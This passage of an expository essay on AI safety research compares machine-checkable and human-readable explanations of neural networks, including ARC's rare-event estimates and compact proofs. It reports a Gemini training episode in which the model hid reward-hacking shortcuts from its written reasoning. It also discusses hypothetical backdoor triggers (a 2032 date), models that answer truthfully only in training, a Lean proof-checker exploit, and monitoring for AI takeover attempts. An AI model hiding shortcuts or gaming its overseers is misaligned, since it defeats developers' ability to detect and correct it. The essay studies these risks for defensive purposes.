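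The versions that were easier to check or read therefore established somewhat less about the running time, though still enough to refute the hypothesis. This mild legibility tax came after the discovery, so it didn't stop anyone from finding the result. Kim and Lee's separate solver and translator follow the same order, solving first and translating afterward.

A fixed checker can even help a model find a proof. Anthropic reports that its models often write Lean alongside a new proof and seem to use the partial formal proofs to test their ideas. In the prover-verifier games, by contrast, having to satisfy the checker seemed to make the problem harder to solve.

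Even when a machine can check a result, human understanding of it can lag far behind. For example, the page that hosts Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) lists how much of the work people understand as "some parts".

### What people still have to read

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes a statement, but someone has to check that the statement is the intended one. This was easy for Fermat's Last Theorem, because the statement is one line long and a program confirmed that it matched the version already in Mathlib. For OpenAI's refutation, Stefan Szeider of TU Wien read the Lean statement and found it correct, though for the weaker bound.

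In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider also uses the paper's parameters to calculate when the new algorithm begins to differ from trying every possibility. Even the version with the best bound searches exhaustively on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. The theorem describes what happens as inputs grow without limit. It does not mean that computers can now solve 3-SAT faster, and checking the steps of the proof would not correct a reader who thought it did.

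People also have to check what a proof assumes. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean marked as correct. The proof used a feature that lets Lean settle a calculation by running compiled code. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) explains that one function for extracting part of a string returned an empty string according to its logical definition, but the whole string when compiled. Anything can be proved from that contradiction. The flaw was not in the kernel, and Lean's list of the axioms behind the proof included an extra one for trusting the compiler, which would have warned anyone who looked. But a search rewarded for accepted proofs might find such a flaw before people do, so even a fixed checker needs some human attention.

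In ARC's problem, the definition of the probability corresponds to the theorem's statement. It consists of the catastrophe detector and the distribution of inputs, neither of which fits on one line. If the detector misses a kind of harm, even a perfect explanation will lead to a correct estimate of the wrong quantity. ARC currently works on computations where the quantity is exactly defined. In the discussion under *Returning to ARC*, it describes a later phase that would deal with observable events, which are still straightforward to define. The hardest cases are properties with no good definition. ARC's example is the presence of a diamond, which it hopes to specify as whatever causes certain regularities in our observations, but it says its account of why this should work is far from complete.

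A deeper difference is that something an explanation leaves out can overturn an estimate of the kind ARC wants, whereas no further fact can overturn the conclusion of a valid Lean proof. In ARC's small logic circuit, the estimate for each half is right, and the combined estimate is wrong only because the explanation doesn't mention the input that the halves share. A program that confirmed every entry in an explanation would accept an incomplete explanation along with a complete one. In the Lean examples, an algorithm can check an enormous proof that nobody reads because correct steps guarantee a correct conclusion, but correct entries in an explanation don't guarantee a correct estimate.

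### No answer key

The prover-verifier experiments depended on problems with known answers, both to train the models and to measure the legibility tax. Kirchner and colleagues describe such problems as the easier case and leave problems without known answers to future work.

When a behaviour is too rare to measure by sampling, researchers have no known probability to test an explanation against. They therefore can't directly compare the accuracy of checkable and uncheckable explanations on the behaviour that matters most, and may not be able to tell whether checkability reduces accuracy there.

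Researchers can test for this loss of accuracy where the correct answer can be calculated or measured. A network with 20-bit inputs has only 1,048,576 possible inputs, so a computer can try them all and get the exact probability of any output. In large models, researchers can use behaviour that is common enough to count. Christiano's *Returning to ARC* gives the example of the rate at which GPT-5.6 solves randomly generated maths problems. Anyone can measure this rate, but no one can yet predict it by analysing how the model works. Researchers could compare a mechanistic estimate of such a rate with the measured value, and see how much less accurate the estimate became when the explanation also had to pass a check.

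The same approach could supply training examples for a verifier. Suppose we scale down the toy catastrophe so that each of the three conditions holds one time in a hundred. If they are independent, all three hold with probability 10⁻⁶. If the first condition raises the chance of the second to one in ten, the probability is 10⁻⁵. A hundred million runs would produce about 100 catastrophes in the first case and about 1,000 in the second, so we could mark an explanation that claims independence as right or wrong. With many such examples, a verifier might learn to spot false claims of independence.

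Applying it to the original problem, where the conditions hold one time in a million, requires us to assume that false claims about very rare events look like false claims about fairly rare ones. Mechanistic estimates are meant to avoid a similar assumption about unseen inputs. An explanation found by a powerful search might also be wrong in ways that the scaled-down examples never included.

A fixed algorithm such as the Lean kernel avoids this difficulty because it doesn't need to be trained on examples with known answers. The lack of an answer key for explanations is therefore a reason to prefer a fixed checker, if one can be found, to a trained verifier.

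### Who pays for a less accurate explanation

In the prover-verifier games, the model that had to be checkable was also the model people would use. Any accuracy it loses means fewer correct answers for its users and gives its developer a commercial reason to skip the training. A less accurate explanation of a network gives a worse estimate of the network but doesn't make the network itself less capable.

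An estimate can also be wrong by a large factor without doing any harm, whereas 167 is a wrong answer to a word problem if the right answer is 168. Suppose a developer will release a model if its estimated probability of catastrophe is below 10⁻¹² per query. If the true probability is 10⁻¹⁸, an estimate a thousand times too high still leads to the right decision.

Underestimates are more dangerous. If the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ and the estimate is a thousand times too low, the model passes. At a billion queries a day, the developer would expect one catastrophe about every 27 years but get one every ten days on average. Users can notice wrong answers from an inaccurate maths model, but the error in the estimate would stay hidden until the first catastrophe.

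Requiring explanations to be checkable can also make the network itself perform worse once developers train it to lower the estimate, as ARC eventually intends. If the only explanation that passes the check can't distinguish a model's ability to write about a crime in a novel from a willingness to help commit one, the estimate will be too high, and training to reduce it will make the model worse at writing novels. The requirement could also add computation. ARC says it is prepared to give up on any method that doesn't scale as well as training itself, so it could reject a method whose checkable explanations are just as accurate but take much more computation to produce.

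Whether a loss of accuracy matters less in explanations than in answers therefore depends on how developers use the estimate. They can tolerate a lot of error, especially overestimation, if they only compare the estimate with a threshold, but much less if they train against it.

### The right number for another reason

Kim and Lee required their translator only to keep the solver's final answer. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish explainable models, whose reasoning we can describe, right or wrong, from legible outputs, which let us verify the answer however the model reached it. A model can be explainable without producing legible outputs, and vice versa. For a word problem, a legible output is usually enough.

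An explanation of a network may give the correct estimate while naming the wrong cause. Suppose a model behaves badly when it is convinced that the year 2032 has arrived, and one input in 10¹² currently convinces it. Suppose also that those inputs all happen to contain a certain rare phrase. One explanation attributes the bad behaviour to the date, and another attributes it to the phrase. Both currently give the correct estimate of 10⁻¹² for the probability of bad behaviour. In 2032, the first would lead to an estimate near 1, while the second would still give about 10⁻¹². A translator judged only on whether it preserved the estimate could replace the first explanation with the second if the phrase were easier for the checker to confirm.

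Christiano wants to understand why a model's predictions are good on its training data so that he can predict where they will stop being good. They might stop, for example, because the model gives true answers only when it classifies its situation as training. An explanation that gives the right number for the wrong reason can't be used to predict this, so his plans depend on getting the reason right.

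Still, the objection doesn't apply if all we want is the probability of catastrophe on one fully specified distribution. Any sound argument for the number will then do, just as any valid proof will do for a theorem. And a checker that examines the network's weights as well as its outputs could reject the explanation based on the phrase, because the weights make the network respond to the date. A developer could also require a translator to preserve the estimates on many distributions, including some with later dates. But this condition would be much stronger than Kim and Lee's and harder to satisfy, so their result gives little reason to expect that explanations could be translated with almost no loss of accuracy.

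### When training changes the text and not the behaviour

A search that must satisfy a checker may end up producing acceptable text without changing anything else. Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a case of this. During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts openly 61% less often, but this did not mean it took fewer. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

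Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the training had worked. An explanation of a network could mislead in the same way if the search that produced it favored explanations that a checker would accept. It might leave out a mechanism that the network still uses but that the checker has trouble confirming.

But the Google case differs from ARC's plan in two ways. First, the same Gemini model produced the reasoning and took the shortcuts, so one round of training could affect both. ARC's explanation comes from a separate search, so changing it can't teach the network to hide anything as long as the network's weights stay fixed. Second, ARC's explanation is used to calculate an estimate, whereas nobody was using the Gemini model's reasoning to calculate how often it took shortcuts. If ARC's explanation omits a mechanism that matters, the estimate will usually be off. Comparing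 the estimate with the measured rate would expose the error for common behaviour, but for rare behaviour there would be no measured rate to compare it with.

The network and its explanation are no longer separate once developers train the network to lower its estimated probability of catastrophe. In the discussion under *Returning to ARC*, a commenter asked why a model that games behavioural tests wouldn't learn to game the explanation too. ARC answered that when two models act alike during training, a score based on how they work could still penalize the one that would go wrong elsewhere, which a score based on behaviour can't do. It added that it would evaluate any such method against a model deliberately trying to get a good score. "Checking an explanation by algorithm instead of by reading" covers the safeguards ARC has proposed.

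Requiring explanations to be checkable would make this problem harder. If the estimate reflects only mechanisms that a checker can confirm, training to lower it favours networks whose harmful mechanisms are difficult to confirm. The loss of accuracy would grow during training and be largest for the behaviour that developers most want to remove. The Google episode is one case involving written reasoning, so we can't judge from it how strong this effect would be, but it shows that a small mistake in where a penalty is applied can produce the effect.

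### What is lost besides error-checking

People read explanations for reasons other than finding mistakes. As a graduate student in 1985, Fortnow spent many hours on an early manuscript of a proof by Johan Håstad, until he felt he had checked every step. When he began to present it, his adviser stopped him and asked for the intuition instead. "I had nothing," he recalls in *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), also on Computational Complexity. He says he understood the result only years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof of it. Checking the steps hadn't given him an understanding he could pass on or use.

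Machine-checked proofs can leave a whole field in this position. A mathematician with a five-year grant to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem said we learn nothing about mathematics from the 11-day proof, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Anthropic itself does not think a formal proof should replace an exposition people can understand.

ARC's exchange about a chess program shows the equivalent for a neural network. The explanation would not teach anyone the rules of chess, but ARC thinks that someone could extract the rules if they had a precise question to which the rules were the answer. Given the rules, an estimator could also predict how often the program would attempt an illegal move. The explanation should also help to find positions where the program plays badly, by identifying the assumptions behind its good play and then violating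 them. We would normally expect these results from someone who understands the program, but ARC hopes to get them without anyone understanding it.

ARC says the system's outputs will never include the word "trying", so an observer who saw the estimated chance of a win fall would have to work out why. ARC proposes to treat an AI's attempt to take control in a similar way. Developers would ask for the chance that an incident would look "horribly wrong" if they investigated it, and that estimate should jump when the attempt begins. ARC concedes that this fails if an investigation would find nothing. Developers could instead ask what would happen if they shut down all the AI systems and investigated at the most revealing moment. ARC thinks this would help a great deal but would not be foolproof.

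Without a readable explanation, then, developers mainly lose help in deciding what to ask. An estimator returns a probability for a property that someone has already specified, whereas a person who understood the network might notice a danger that nobody had thought of. This is a reason to want readable explanations, but the estimate itself doesn't have to rest on one. Developers could use a rough, readable summary to suggest questions and an unreadable explanation to answer them. Errors in the summary might cause them to miss a question, but would not make the estimates less accurate.

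## Proofs about networks: cheaper to check, weaker in what they guarantee

If researchers turn an explanation of a network into a proof, a fixed algorithm can check it. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* for a network small enough to test on every possible input. They wrote many proofs that the network is accurate, some needing far less computation to check than others, and recorded how much accuracy each could guarantee. The proof that took the most computation to check guaranteed 99.92%, and the kinds that took the least guaranteed about 30%. This is the most direct measurement of how much an explanation of a network loses when it is made easier to check, although the loss here is a weaker guarantee rather than the lower accuracy seen in maths solutions.

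### A network that finds the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 one-layer transformers, each from a different random start, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Transformers are the type of network behind today's language models, which have many more layers. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

The researchers then worked out how the networks do it. Each has one attention head, a component that gives every number in the input a weight and passes the numbers on in proportion to their weights. The weight is about 3.4 times higher for each step up in size, so if the input contains 50 and 47, the 50 gets about 40 times the weight of the 47. The head then copies the number with the most weight into the output. The rest of the network, including anything that depends on the order of the numbers,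 has very little effect.

Each proof combines a program with a general argument. The program reads the network's weights and computes a number b. The argument, which people write once, shows that for any weights, b is no higher than the true accuracy. Running the program on a particular network therefore proves that its accuracy is at least b. The argument is short compared with the record of the program's run, so checking a proof takes roughly as many arithmetic operations as the run itself.

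The researchers devised 102 proof strategies of this kind. The brute-force proof runs the network on every input. The cubic proof uses a theorem that if such a network is right on certain simple sequences, each with at most three different numbers, it is also right on the more varied sequences built from them. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, which is 64 here. The other hundred strategies are variants of a sub-cubic proof, which does not check every combination of three numbers.

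### Allowing for the worst in every unexplained part

A sub-cubic proof saves work by treating parts of the network separately, even when they depend on the same number. Suppose one part adds 10 to the score of the correct answer when that number is high and subtracts 10 when it is low, while another part does the opposite. Together they always contribute 0. But because the proof treats them separately, it has to allow for both subtracting 10 at once, a total of −20, which can never happen.

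Researchers often test an explanation by ablation. They remove the parts of the network that the explanation doesn't cover, for example by setting them to zero, and check whether the behaviour survives. A proof has to hold whatever those parts do, so it in effect sets them to the values that would hurt performance most, which Gross and colleagues call a *pessimal ablation*.

Understanding the network better can make this less wasteful. If the researchers know that the first part depends almost entirely on the shared number, they can add the first part's average effect to the second part before looking for the worst case. The two contributions then cancel, and the worst-case treatment applies only to a small remainder. In the sub-cubic proof, this change raised the average guaranteed accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same number of operations, so about half of the final guarantee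 came from writing a better proof.

### What each saving cost

The table gives averages over the 151 networks, with operation counts rounded to the nearest power of two. The last column is 100% minus the guarantee, which is the highest failure rate that the proof does not rule out.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Failure rate left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 0.08% (the true rate) |
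| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.31% | 4.69% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 29.8% |
| Quadratic for attention scores | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 68.4% |
| Quadratic for attention scores and the direct path | 2²¹ | 28.3% | 71.7% |

The direct path is the route by which the last number in the input influences the output without passing through the attention head.

Going from brute force to the cubic proof cuts the work of checking by a factor of about four million and lowers the guarantee by 4.6 percentage points. Going from the cubic to the sub-cubic proof cuts the work by only a factor of 16 and lowers the guarantee by another 25 points. Each halving of the work therefore lowers the guarantee by about 0.2 points in the first step and more than 6 in the second. The quadratic proofs lower it by a further 39 to 42 points and save almost no work on a network of this size, because checking the copying step takes as much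 work as before. The researchers found no way to bound that step with little computation, which they attribute partly to not understanding how the network does the copying.

The cubic proof also works on longer inputs. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, a brute-force proof would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, or 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof takes under two minutes and guarantees at least 88.4% accuracy. Sampling is still much more accurate for behaviour this common. Ten thousand random inputs would be enough to estimate the networks' true accuracy, about 99.5%, to within roughly 0.15 points, but the estimate would lack the proof's certainty.

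### Noise that adds up only on paper

Among proofs of the same length, a closer match between the explanation and the network gave a better guarantee. Many of the proofs that take less computation to check treat a number's attention score as depending only on its size. In a typical network, this pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest one, and networks with a higher ratio got tighter bounds. For the simplest proofs of this type, the ratio accounted for about 41% of the variation in the bound. The effect was modest, though, since on the fitted line a ratio of 750 corresponds to a bound only about five points higher than a ratio of 490.

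Across different types of proof, the relationship reverses, and those that use more understanding guarantee less, because the researchers used the extra understanding to shorten them. Unless a network can be compressed without loss, a shorter description of it leaves more out, no matter how good the explanation behind it is.

Much of what the explanation leaves out looks like noise. The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices, each of which contains a few strong patterns and a residue with no visible structure. In the network that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, multiplying the four residues together showed that they shift the difference between two scores by less than 1.85. The method that needs the least computation skips this multiplication. It bounds each matrix separately and assumes their errors combine in the worst possible way, which gives a limit of 97.

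Increasing a number by one step changes its score by about 7, so the actual noise is equivalent to about a quarter of a step, and the low-compute bound to about fourteen steps. That bound therefore doesn't rule out the network giving more weight to a 40 than to a 50. A calculation that takes more compute lowers the bound to 5.7. Using the low-compute bound instead is the main reason the quadratic proofs guarantee so little.

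The researchers suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors don't build up from layer to layer. If so, better explanations would not solve the problem, and it would be worse in deep networks than in this single-layer one.

### ARC's estimate for the same network

ARC funded this research, but concluded from it that provable guarantees will not work for large networks. According to ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, proof is too strict a standard because it has to account for every way the parts of a network might interact, including ways irrelevant to the behaviour in question. Showing that parts don't interact means proving a lack of structure, which is notoriously hard. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of pi's decimal digits are zeros, although treating the digits as random gives that answer immediately.

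ARC proposes to reason about networks in the second way. Its estimator would assume no structure except what the explanation describes, then give a best guess. ARC called the result a heuristic explanation, the forerunner of what it now calls a mechanistic estimate. The conclusion is *defeasible*, meaning that it may need revision when someone finds more structure.

Suppose a hundred small errors, each +1 or −1, add up to a total error. A proof that uses no other information about them has to allow for a total of 100. If the errors are independent, the total is typically around 10, and an estimate that assumes independence would use that figure. But if the errors all have the same cause, the total is 100, and the estimate is ten times too low.

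The difference is far larger for the toy catastrophe that requires three one-in-a-million conditions. If nobody can prove anything about how the conditions are related, a proof can show only that all three hold with probability at most 10⁻⁶. If a hidden dependence between two of them makes the true probability 10⁻¹⁵, this bound is correct but a billion times too high, while the estimate that assumes independence is a thousand times too low.

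ARC tried its approach on the network that finds the largest of four numbers. A draft by Gabriel Wu describes the heuristic estimate, which roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them. ARC reports that the estimates are "much closer to the true accuracy of the model" than the proved bounds are, though its post gives no figures.

This result is hard to judge without figures. The cubic bound was only 4.6 percentage points too low, so an estimate that was off by a full point could still count as much closer. But a one-point error would make the estimate useless for predicting failures, because it is more than ten times the network's true failure rate of 0.08%. The quadratic proofs would be a more demanding comparison, since most of their loss comes from noise that probably has no structure, which is where ARC's default assumption should help most.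 Gross and colleagues also suggest replacing worst-case treatment with heuristic guarantees about the typical case.

The drawback of heuristic estimates is that they may be too high or too low when the explanation is incomplete, and the error can't be detected from the estimate alone. A proof based on an incomplete explanation gives a looser bound but remains true. ARC hopes to make its estimates reliable by searching thoroughly for structure. "Checking an explanation by algorithm instead of by reading" covers its proposals for telling when a search has been thorough enough, including surprise accounting.

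### Proofs about addition and permutations

In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) applied the method to a network with nonlinear neurons, which the first study had left out. The network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 59. They found that groups of its neurons approximate an integral, the area under a curve, by adding up rectangles, one per neuron. By trying every input, they measured an error of 3% to 5% of the integral's size. The upper limit they could prove on this error, in time proportional to the number of neurons, was 48% to 70%, or 11 to 16 times the measured error.

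Yip and colleagues know roughly why the limit is so loose. The proof allows for a curve that is as steep as possible everywhere, with all the resulting errors adding up. In the real network, some stretches of the curve have too many rectangles and neighbouring stretches have too few, so the errors partly cancel. They could see the cancellation but had no efficient way to calculate it. As with the attention scores, the explanation was good, but accuracy was lost in turning it into a proof that takes little computation to check.

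The results were quite different for networks that combine permutations of five objects. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 such networks and wrote a verifier that takes a network's weights and an explanation and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The bound must be valid whatever the explanation, so a false explanation can make it useless but can never raise it above the network's true accuracy. The prover-verifier games, which used a trained verifier, could only approximate this guarantee, known as soundness.

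The verifier first builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly. Because of the explanation's symmetry, a single run establishes how well the idealized network does on all 14,400 inputs. The verifier then calculates how far the real network's scores could be from the idealized ones, and counts the inputs where this difference is too small to change the answer. The whole check takes 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input.

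The guarantee was close to 100% for about half of the networks and zero for the rest. All 100 networks were accurate, so a guarantee of zero did not mean that a network performed poorly. Wu and colleagues inspected the networks with poor bounds and found that many of them did not work as the explanation described. The guarantee averaged 91.7% across the 55% of networks without this deviation. Checking a correct explanation could therefore take a third of the computation of brute force with little loss in the guarantee, although this saving is tiny compared with the cubic proof's four-millionfold reduction.

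Requiring a proof improved the explanations in this case. An earlier explanation of such networks gave a guarantee of zero for all 100 networks. The researchers who proposed it had tested it by altering parts of a network and observing the effects, and found no evidence against it. Wu and colleagues repeated the tests on a network they knew the explanation could not fit, and again the results did not count against it. They found the gaps in that explanation, and in their own, only when they attempted a proof.

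Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, compare four ways of explaining networks against standards from the philosophy of science, such as accuracy and simplicity. They single out compact proofs as promising because these take many of the standards into account. Jaburi also worked on the permutation networks, so this assessment is not independent. Wu and colleagues regard a tight bound as strong evidence for an explanation, but a loose one as only weak evidence against it, because the proof may rest on needlessly harsh worst-case assumptions.

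### Explanations found by machine

People worked out all of these explanations and wrote their proofs by hand for each task, which would be infeasible for a large model. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to construct a proof from a crosscoder, a second network trained to represent a model's activations at many layers using one shared set of features. The same procedure would work for any model that has a crosscoder.

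So far the procedure works only in principle. The researchers tried it on a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories, and got meaningful bounds within single layers but none for the whole model, again because possible errors build up across layers. To bound the error at one layer, the proof multiplies the previous layer's bound by the most that the layer could amplify an error, then adds any new error. If each layer could triple an error, an initial bound of 0.001 would grow to about 59 after ten layers, even if the real errors stayed small.

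The same researchers also trained crosscoders to be easier to use in a proof. A proof is simplest when one feature dominates the input to each neuron, because the other features then amount to a small error. In an ordinary crosscoder, the dominant feature accounts for about 30% of the total input. Penalising the other features during training raised this to 60% and barely reduced how well the crosscoder reproduced the model's internal activity. Raising it to 80% increased the reconstruction error by 20%.

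This is the closest anyone has come to measuring a legibility tax on an explanation found by machine, and the first part of the improvement came with almost no loss of accuracy. But a 20% increase in reconstruction error can accompany a larger loss in the model's performance. When the researchers replaced the activity at the model's second layer with the crosscoder's version, the crosscoder trained at the same penalty strength preserved only half as much of the model's performance as the ordinary one. Even the penalized crosscoder did not produce a useful proof about the whole model, so the total loss of accuracy needed to make such an explanation checkable is still unknown.

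Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, got a more encouraging result for a narrower guarantee. Researchers often read a model through a simpler stand-in for one of its layers, such as a sparse autoencoder, which describes the layer's activity using a small number of active features. Ladner and Althoff calculated certified limits on how far a stand-in can depart from the model when someone replaces words in a sentence with synonyms. For GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the limits were looser in later layers. Deliberate attacks also found larger errors there, so the looser limits were not just a result of cautious mathematics.

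Ladner and Althoff then retrained the stand-in for one layer with the certified limit as part of its training objective. The limit fell by about 90%, attacks became less effective, and the number of active features fell by 81%, which should also make the stand-in easier to read. Training for checkability improved the explanation by the measure they cared about, worst-case error, but a lower worst-case error need not mean greater accuracy on ordinary text. The guarantees also cover only one layer at a time. When the wording changed, the researchers could prove for only two or three of the 20 most active features that they would stay in the top 20, which they attribute largely to the instability of GPT-2.

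### Whether a loose bound is a wrong answer

OpenAI's checkable prover solved fewer maths problems, whereas using a proof that is faster to check doesn't change how well the network performs. The sub-cubic proof correctly guarantees that the network is right on at least 70.2% of inputs. It leaves the rest undecided, although the network answers nearly all of them correctly, for an overall accuracy of 99.92%. In the terms used for maths solutions, making the proof faster to check reduced coverage but not accuracy.

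A loose bound also errs in a known direction, since it can make a safe model look dangerous but can't make a dangerous model look safe. ARC's estimates lack this protection in exchange for being closer to the truth on average.

For rare behaviour, though, a loss of coverage can make a proof worthless. To save work, the sub-cubic proofs can skip inputs whose largest numbers are close together and count them all as failures. Suppose a proof skips every input that contains the number just below its maximum. The remaining inputs make up (63/64)⁴ of the total, or 93.9%, so the proof can never show that the failure rate is below 6.1%, even for a network that makes no mistakes. Such a proof would be useless for checking whether a model fails once in a trillion queries, because that requires leaving no more than one input in a trillion undecided.

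## How much behaviour human-readable explanations leave out

A person can check an explanation only if it is fairly short and uses concepts they can learn. Explanations written for people therefore describe the main parts of a network and treat the rest as noise. Unlike a proof, a written explanation doesn't have to account for the effect of what it leaves out, so a reader can find it convincing and still use it to calculate the wrong figure for the network's behaviour.

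Human-readable explanations can leave out behaviour even in very small networks. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters that perform simple tasks on short sequences of numbers. ARC has spent the most time on the networks that find the position of the second-largest number. It fully understands one with 10 parameters and more or less understands one with 32, but does not understand one with 432.

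### From 10 parameters to 432

The 10-parameter network takes two numbers, x₀ and x₁, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. Its task is to find the position of the second-largest number, which is the smaller of the two. It calculates a score for each position and picks the position with the higher score. Let Δ be the second position's score minus the first's. The network is right if Δ is positive whenever x₀ is larger and negative whenever x₁ is larger.

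The network's only nonlinear step replaces negative values with zero. This step divides the plane of possible inputs (x₀, x₁) into six wedges that meet at the origin. Within each wedge, Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁ for some positive numbers a₀ and a₁. ARC worked out from the weights that Δ has the correct sign throughout four of the wedges. The line x₀ = x₁, where the network should switch answers, runs through the other two. In those wedges a₀ and a₁ differ by about one part in 2,048, so the network switches answers along a line tilted very slightly away from the correct one.

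The network makes its mistakes in the two slivers between these lines, which together span an angle of about 1/2¹¹ radians. An input is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the error rate is about 1 in 2π × 2¹¹, or 1 in 13,000, very close to the rate ARC measured. The calculation took a few operations, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to be as precise.

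The 32-parameter network reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries in the network's weights to avoid checking every region separately, and produced estimates about as efficient as sampling. But the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps a network takes, and the 432-parameter network takes ten, one for each number it reads.

ARC found some readable features among that network's 16 neurons. One neuron approximately stores the largest number before the latest one. Another stores how much the latest number raised that maximum. Two more store the maximum with one earlier number left out, minus the latest number. Such features are useful because leaving out a number changes the maximum only when that number is the largest. With 3, 9 and 7, leaving out the 9 lowers the maximum to 7, the second-largest number. ARC used this idea to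 build a 22-neuron network by hand. It uses all ten of these "leave-one-out" maximums and is right 99% of the time.

The trained network is right 95.3% of the time, but ARC could not use what it understood of the network to estimate that figure adequately. It had made sense of five neurons, but most of the other 11 have denser connections. It had not matched most of the trained neurons to neurons in the hand-built network, or worked out how much error its approximations introduced. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate the accuracy of such networks as well as sampling does with the same amount of computation.

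### Why a readable account can give the wrong number

In readable terms, the 10-parameter network compares two numbers and picks the smaller. This description is good, but it implies an error rate of zero. The real error rate comes from a mismatch of one part in 2,048 between two coefficients, a detail that anyone summarizing the network would leave out. An explanation of how a network succeeds can omit many small imperfections and still be useful, but an estimate of how often it fails depends on them.

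Someone who used the hand-built network's 99% as an estimate for the 432-parameter network would put the failure rate at 1%, when it is 4.7%. Running the trained network on 33 random inputs would typically give an estimate about as close. The hand-built network shows one way to do the task, but the trained network has too few neurons to do it in exactly that way.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish two standards in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activity layer by layer. The hand-built network comes fairly close to the first standard, though not close enough for rare failures, and has not met the second.

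However, AlgZoo doesn't show that readability is the obstacle, because ARC has no unreadable explanation of the 432-parameter network that does better. ARC expects that a good estimate would have to combine readable features with a more exhaustive analysis, done mostly by algorithm. If so, the estimate would still use people's understanding of the five neurons.

### Replacing a model's activity with parts people can name

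Researchers can measure what an explanation of a language model leaves out by deleting everything the explanation doesn't cover and seeing how much worse the model predicts text. For several years they mostly used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activity with a few active features. In 2024, OpenAI estimated that passing GPT-4's activity through a sparse autoencoder made it perform like a model trained with about a tenth of the computation.

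More recently, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried to do without the stand-in by studying a model's individual neurons. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, they used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that processes each token (a word or word fragment) with only a few of its many sub-networks. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in those sub-networks to zero. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 2.9%. If a model typically gave the correct next token a probability of 13.5%, this rise would reduce it to about 12.8%.

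This is a small loss of accuracy for removing so much activity, but the result may not hold as well for other models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026) allowed 23 open models the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each had to keep. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many per token. The number of active neurons matters more than the share to a person trying to follow what the model is doing.

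The 2.9% is also an average over ordinary text, so it is a poor guide to rare behaviour. Suppose the original model gives a harmful token a probability of 10⁻⁹ and the simplified model gives it 10⁻⁶. The simplified model overestimates the probability a thousandfold, but its average loss changes by only about a millionth because the token almost never occurs. A researcher who chose the explanation with the lowest loss would have little reason to notice this error.

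The connections between features can also be misleading, even if every feature has a clear meaning. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies connections that are irrelevant or harmful to a model's behaviour. They arise because a model has to fit the interactions between many features into far fewer dimensions. Two features that are never active together on real text can still have a strong connection, which wrongly suggests that the connection contributes to the model's behaviour.

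Anthropic researchers hope to identify these connections and remove them, leaving a sparse model that people could read more like a computer program. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections went unused across millions of tokens. Deleting them would make normal behaviour much simpler to explain. But a connection unused in ten million tokens could still matter once in a billion, when an unusual input activates both of the features it links. Anyone who deletes it is assuming that new inputs will behave like those already seen.

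### Describing neurons in words

Until recently, most researchers thought individual neurons were too confusing to describe. Many seemed to respond to unrelated things, like one in an early image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2023, Anthropic had a person rate the neurons in a small one-layer language model, and the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, which meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. In an OpenAI project the same year, about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

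In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that researchers misread this evidence. Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these halves had one main function, another 7% or so had two related ones, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Many apparently unrelated functions turned out to be related. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

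The gap between 1.7% and 90% partly reflects better tools and newer models, but the two figures also come from different measures. Cammarata warns that the 90% depends on what counts as one job for a neuron and how many of its weak activations are included. Including more tends to bring in more loosely related topics.

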